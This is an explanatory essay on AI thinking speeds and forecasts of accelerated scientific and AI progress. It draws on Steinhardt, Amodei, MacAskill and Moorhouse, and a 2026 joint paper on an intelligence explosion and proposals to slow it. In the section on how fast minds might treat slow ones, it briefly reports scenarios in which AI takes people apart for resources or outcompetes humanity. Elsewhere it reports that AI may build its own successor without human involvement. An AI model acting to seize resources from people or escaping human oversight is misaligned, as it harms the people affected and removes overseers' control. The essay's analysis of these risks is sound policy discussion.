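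But a fast mind doesn't have to experience the wait. An em could pause until the answer arrived, just as a language model does nothing between messages. The delay would then matter only if the world changed in the meantime, for example because a rival hadn't paused. So even fast minds that never felt impatient would have a reason to avoid slow ones, but only when they were competing or had other urgent business.

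### A society that speeds up together

Hutter considers a virtual society in which minds and their surroundings speed up by the same amount. Its members would not notice the change, because everything around them would keep pace with their thoughts. If they could see the real world, it would seem to slow down. If their speed rose to infinity within a finite time, the real world would seem to stop, and they would live through an endless future before a certain date in the real world.

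People outside would at first see an explosion of activity. They could record it and watch it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. At 1,000 times human speed, one hour of events would take six weeks to watch at human speed. Later, their equipment would be too slow to record it. Hutter adds that an efficient society would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random noise. He suggests that outsiders might eventually see an interesting physical process without recognising it as a society.

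The noise depends partly on the insiders' choices. Hutter accepts that they might slow down to talk to outsiders and give them information as fast as they could absorb it, but he expects such exchanges will eventually become impossible.

The claim that insiders notice nothing also requires a uniform speed-up, which is possible only if the computers also move closer together or the society was never limited by signal delays. If the society's computers were spread across a continent and became 1,000 times faster, messages between them would seem to take 1,000 times as long, and the members would notice, much as Hanson's ems notice the size of their cities.

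### Whether wars would come more often

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued that fast thinking alone would not speed up history as a whole. Some people expect AI to have this effect, so that one year would contain as many wars and crises as many years do now. If a society as large as ours thought 100 times faster, but each member made a decision only once every 100 years, Barnett would expect fewer wars per year, because hardly anyone would be making a decision at a given time.

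He also considered faster economic growth and a higher rate of good decisions. Both have increased greatly in the past, and war doesn't seem to have become much more frequent, but he called this evidence highly tentative.

Barnett's opponent in the discussion compared the change to redefining a year as ten trips around the Sun. Each new "year" would contain ten times as many decisions and wars. The opponent expected AI to raise the rate of thinking about a thousandfold, far more than in the past cases Barnett had in mind.

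The number of wars per year is the number of decisions that could start one, multiplied by the chance that each does. The comparison with a longer year works if everything speeds up together, as in Hutter's virtual society. If only thinking speeds up, armies still take weeks to move and elections still come every few years, so there may be few extra occasions for war.

Faster thinking could also affect the chance of war. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, and about five between Islamabad and Delhi. To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, those flights would seem to last about three weeks and three and a half days. The extra time to think might prevent a war over a false alarm, but the radar would supply no more information, and a human leader who had to approve the response would still have only minutes. Hanson bases his own predictions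 about war among ems on factors other than speed. He thinks that their poverty makes war more likely, that their age makes it less likely, and that big cities mean fewer small wars but more big ones.

Barnett also doubted that very fast minds would make the most important decisions. He noted that people preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 even though it was slower, and guessed that for these decisions they would choose systems no more than 10 to 100 times faster than a person. OpenAI has since begun selling the same model at two speeds, so customers can buy speed without accepting a weaker model. This weakens his example, but his guess could still be right if better answers keep requiring longer reasoning.

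### How the fast might treat the slow

Critch and Hanson both imagine AI minds far faster than people, but they expect very different outcomes for people. In Critch's scenario, the machines might take people apart for fuel or carbon. One reader replied that a superintelligence could get carbon more easily elsewhere, and might find people interesting as the only creatures to have built one. In Hanson's scenario, people live comfortably on investment income, far from the em cities. He argues that ems could protect weak groups through the same institutions that keep the peace among strong ones.

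In Hutter's view, the outcome depends on how the fast society grows. If it uses a fixed amount of matter more and more efficiently, outsiders can watch in safety. If it turns more and more matter into computers, outsiders have to compete with it for resources, and he expects them to lose.

We can't tell from the speed ratio which of these is right, but we can use it to see how durable Hanson's institutions would need to be. If a retired person's savings kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, they would grow almost 17-million-fold in two years. But if she checked her account once a week, a typical em would experience 19 years between checks. Over those two years, the ems would have to respect her property for 2,000 years of their own time, which is longer than most human legal systems have lasted.

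## Forecasts and surveys of the coming pace

Forecasts of how fast science or society will change are harder to check than forecasts of how fast models will write. Writing speed can be timed, but people have to agree on what counts as ten years of progress before they can measure it. Some well-known forecasts cover both, and they usually predict less change than readers would expect from the thinking speeds they predict.

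### How fast models will think

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) predicted that the large language models of 2030 would process words about five times as fast as people. He thought there was a 50% chance that the figure would be between 0.5 and 20 times human speed, but said this range was probably too narrow.

Steinhardt took the speed of human thought to be 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. He measured the models by having them count upwards from 1 and timing answers of different lengths, which separated the writing speed from the delay before the first token. GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute, about the same as human thought, and GPT-3.5 wrote 1,641. Larger models would be slower, while better chips and software would make them faster, and after more than ten hours of studying the trends he was still very unsure which would matter more. He chose five times human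 speed partly because he expected users to gain little from higher speeds.

A year later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a higher figure in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), where he assumes that future AI systems will take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. This range mainly describes the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Until then, larger models had slowed AI systems down about as much as faster chips had sped them up, and he assumes this will continue.

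OpenAI's two tiers for GPT-5.6 Sol show how these figures compare with what companies sell in 2026:

| Forecast | Human activity | Predicted ratio | Standard tier | Ultrafast tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Thinking, at 500 tokens a minute | 5 in 2030 | 6.5 | 90 |
| Amodei | Writing, here typing at 51 words a minute | 10 to 100 | 47 | 660 |

The ordinary service has passed Steinhardt's central estimate four years early. He had expected companies to lose interest in speed once models were somewhat faster than people can read, but higher speeds have remained useful because models also generate hidden reasoning.

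The figure for human thought is less certain than the one for machines. People seem to think in fragments, and the figure of 380 words a minute counts only the words in those fragments. In the research Steinhardt used, the rate is about 4,200 words a minute if each fragment is expanded into a full sentence. By that measure, the Standard tier is slower than a person, and Ultrafast is only eight times faster.

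A service's speed can also change after its release. According to a comment on Steinhardt's post, one version of GPT-4 wrote about 3,000 tokens a minute when it was new but only about 1,200 later. It may have slowed because more customers were sharing the same chips.

### Paying for more speed

Steinhardt also predicted that an operator could raise the speed from five to 125 times human speed by cutting throughput to a fifth. He based this on his rule for partly idle chips, with *k* = 5. Ultrafast comes close to that speed, but it runs on special chips and has no published price, so it doesn't show whether he was right about the tradeoff.

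He estimated that the computing used to train a model in 2030 could instead run it for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. He also says that 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed could each do a year's work in three days. But under his rule, the same chips could run only 14,400 copies at that speed, because the number of copies falls by a factor of *k*³. Each would do 25 years' work in 2.4 months. Running 360,000 copies at that speed would require 25 times as many chips.

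Steinhardt describes such a model as a sped-up worker, not a sped-up human, because it would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He guessed that it could do several human days of work before someone had to correct or restart it. If that means three eight-hour days, a model at five times human speed would need attention about every five hours, and one at 90 times human speed would need it every 16 minutes. People would need to check faster models more often unless the models also became more reliable.

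### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's best-known forecast covers the years after someone builds "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He expects it to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That would speed up research about tenfold, even though each copy would think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

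He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. He argues that more talent could increase their rate at least tenfold:

- The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments.
- Many discoveries could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
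- Many successful projects were small and seemed unpromising at first, so ingenuity may matter more than money.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at the same time.

Some of this may have other explanations. A researcher who has made one major discovery usually gets more money and better equipment, which makes the next one easier. It is also easier to see in hindsight that CRISPR was worth pursuing. In the 1980s it was one of countless oddities in bacteria, and most of the others may have led nowhere.

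Amodei doubts that biology could advance by 100 years in a single year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. The second average rate is at least as high, so he is not objecting to the rate. Cells grow at their own speed, and some experiments can't start until others have finished, so one year leaves time for only a few rounds of experiments. Ten years would allow more rounds, and laboratories could run a huge number of experiments in each.

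Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only slightly better than nothing or than existing ones. Small effects slow trials partly because a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. But a larger effect doesn't shorten a trial when the disease takes years to develop. Amodei thinks people might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he forecasts and not yet know they had.

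In an online discussion of Amodei's essay, one reader objected that Amodei gives no reason to expect AI systems to remain only slightly smarter than people for five to ten years. If AI beats the best human experts in 2027 and people then go as fast as possible, the reader expects energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. Energy production would have to double about every three months for eight years, faster than Binder's central estimate of a doubling every four to eight months for an economy already designed for growth. Amodei agrees that AI will probably be used to build better AI, but he expects the effect on other sciences to be limited, because experiments and data would still hold them back.

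### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from Forethought, makes a similar forecast for technology as a whole, based on the supply of research labour rather than on individual discoveries. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing available to run models grows 2.5-fold. The number of AI researchers could therefore grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. This growth makes little difference while AI systems do only a small share of research. But once they do as much as people, total research effort will start to grow almost as fast as AI research effort.

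MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time, allowing for discoveries getting harder and researchers' work overlapping. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI systems don't speed up their own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which would be enough for more than 300 years of progress.

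These results are easier to compare in doublings. A 600-fold increase is about nine doublings and a ten-million-fold increase is about 23, so each doubling adds roughly 11 to 13 years of progress. This makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in estimating research effort. If the conservative scenario's estimate were 1,000 times too high, correcting it would remove ten doublings and still leave enough for a century of progress.

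Mistakes about experiments could change the forecast much more. To allow for slow physical work, MacAskill and Moorhouse require ten times as much research effort as before, which assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. If thinking and experiments had equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra thinking could at most double the pace of research, and a century of progress would still take about 50 years.

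They expect a higher limit, partly because, like Davidson, they think abundant thinking would lead to better experiments. Researchers could also learn more from old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and later to run them with robots.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that the slowest fields don't limit the average pace of progress. If half of all fields advanced 20 times as fast as before and the rest stopped completely, the average would still be ten times the old pace. But a high average doesn't help people who depend on a slow field, since a century of progress in mathematics would not give a patient a new drug. The calculation also holds only if the fast fields don't need results from the slow ones.

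The economic model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) produces explosive growth even sooner. In one simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors lead to this singularity within six years.

### Years of AI progress in months

In September 2026, 22 researchers warned in the paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that automated AI research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Their claim is about AI research, not biology or technology in general. The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

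They argue that only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. They also cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

Even if AI systems' share of the work is growing rapidly, that share doesn't show how much faster research has become. Suppose the 26% originally took 26% of the time, and AI systems now did it instantly. By Amdahl's law, research would be 1.35 times as fast. To fit three years of progress into three months, it would have to be 12 times as fast, which would require AI systems to do about 92% of the original work instantly. This calculation leaves out any research AI systems might do that people would never have had time for.

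The joint paper presents an intelligence explosion as possible but not certain. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper accepts that limited hardware, hard-to-automate tasks and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent it. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) adds that the effects outside AI might take longer, because people would have to build supply chains for new technologies.

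정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, reports that the authors think AI could, within two years, automate most AI research projects that take people months. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, had already put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He calls this a reluctant conclusion. His forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and such a system could still need many months to train its successor.

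The people in METR's survey expected much less change in their own work, with its value rising by only a quarter in the year to March 2027. They could be right even if AI research speeds up greatly afterwards.

### Proposals to slow down

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years to show what a tenfold acceleration would mean for governments. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The outcome could be the same if people also thought and acted ten times faster, but if only technology sped up, it would be as though everyone were awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

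The joint paper calls on governments to prepare before progress speeds up. InfoCom lists several of its proposals, including auditors inside AI companies, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and the power to stop high-stakes experiments. Companies would also report how much of their research is automated, and regulators could then require a company to reduce or pause its work if it failed to meet safety standards. MK.ru reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let independent experts evaluate their models, which is a much smaller step than letting a government set their pace.

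MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss three ways to slow the fastest period. A country or group of countries with a large lead could pause without falling behind, and might persuade others to accept its lead by promising to share the benefits. Governments could also require safety tests before a model's release. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise countries that ignored them would gain an advantage.

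Their third suggestion is to speed up some AI research now. If researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms early, fewer will remain when AI systems take over the work, and the fastest period will be less extreme. People would also have good AI advice for longer before the hardest decisions. But this could bring dangerous systems sooner, and it fails if early discoveries make later ones easier instead of leaving fewer to find.

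Two points in Amodei's 2024 essay could be used to argue against slowing down, although he doesn't use them that way. He wrote that market forces make the basic development of AI seem inevitable. If so, a company that stopped would mainly lose its place to another. And if he is right about medicine, any delay postpones cures. But he also thought the pace he described was probably close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls it deeply unclear whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will give people.

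People could respond in time more easily if they agreed beforehand on what marks the start of the fast period. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest marking it when AI has automated half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's 26% would be about half of that threshold, but the company still supervises that work, and there is no agreed way to measure the share.

### How the forecasts have fared

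Forecasts of what AI can do have often been too cautious. In 2023 Steinhardt cited a median forecast of 2028 for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, taken from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar surprise with PhD-level science questions, on which GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing but the best models outperformed experts 18 months later.

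This record is less informative about forecasts of the pace of events, because a model can do well in an exam long before it changes how quickly anyone develops a drug. Among the developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied, AI multiplied lines of code by 17 but releases by only 1.3, so a forecaster who predicted the first figure could still have been badly wrong about the second.

The forecasts of a century of progress in a decade haven't been properly tested yet. Amodei's five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists. He thought this could happen as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, so a late arrival would not prove him wrong. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a short summary of the longer paper, is more specific about the start, saying the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out".

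*Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025, updated October 2026), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that spending on computing and research can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. On this argument, either AI systems will be able to keep up the pace of AI progress themselves by around then, or progress will start to slow.

### What the forecasters stand to gain

Many of these forecasters have a stake in what people believe about AI. Amodei runs a company that sells it, and he acknowledges that such companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI's benefits. Clark and Pachocki also work for AI companies, although InfoCom notes that they signed the joint paper in a personal capacity. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes investors and companies organising themselves around AI that improves itself. One start-up, Recursive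 Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue this, from investors who have reason to hope that forecasts of rapid improvement are right.

Warnings can serve a company's interests too, because they make its products sound powerful, and strict rules may be harder for smaller competitors to follow. But limits on the growth of capabilities would also restrict OpenAI and Anthropic, so self-interest doesn't easily explain why their senior staff would ask for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse have less money at stake, but they work for an organisation that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress, and whose work would matter less if progress were slow.
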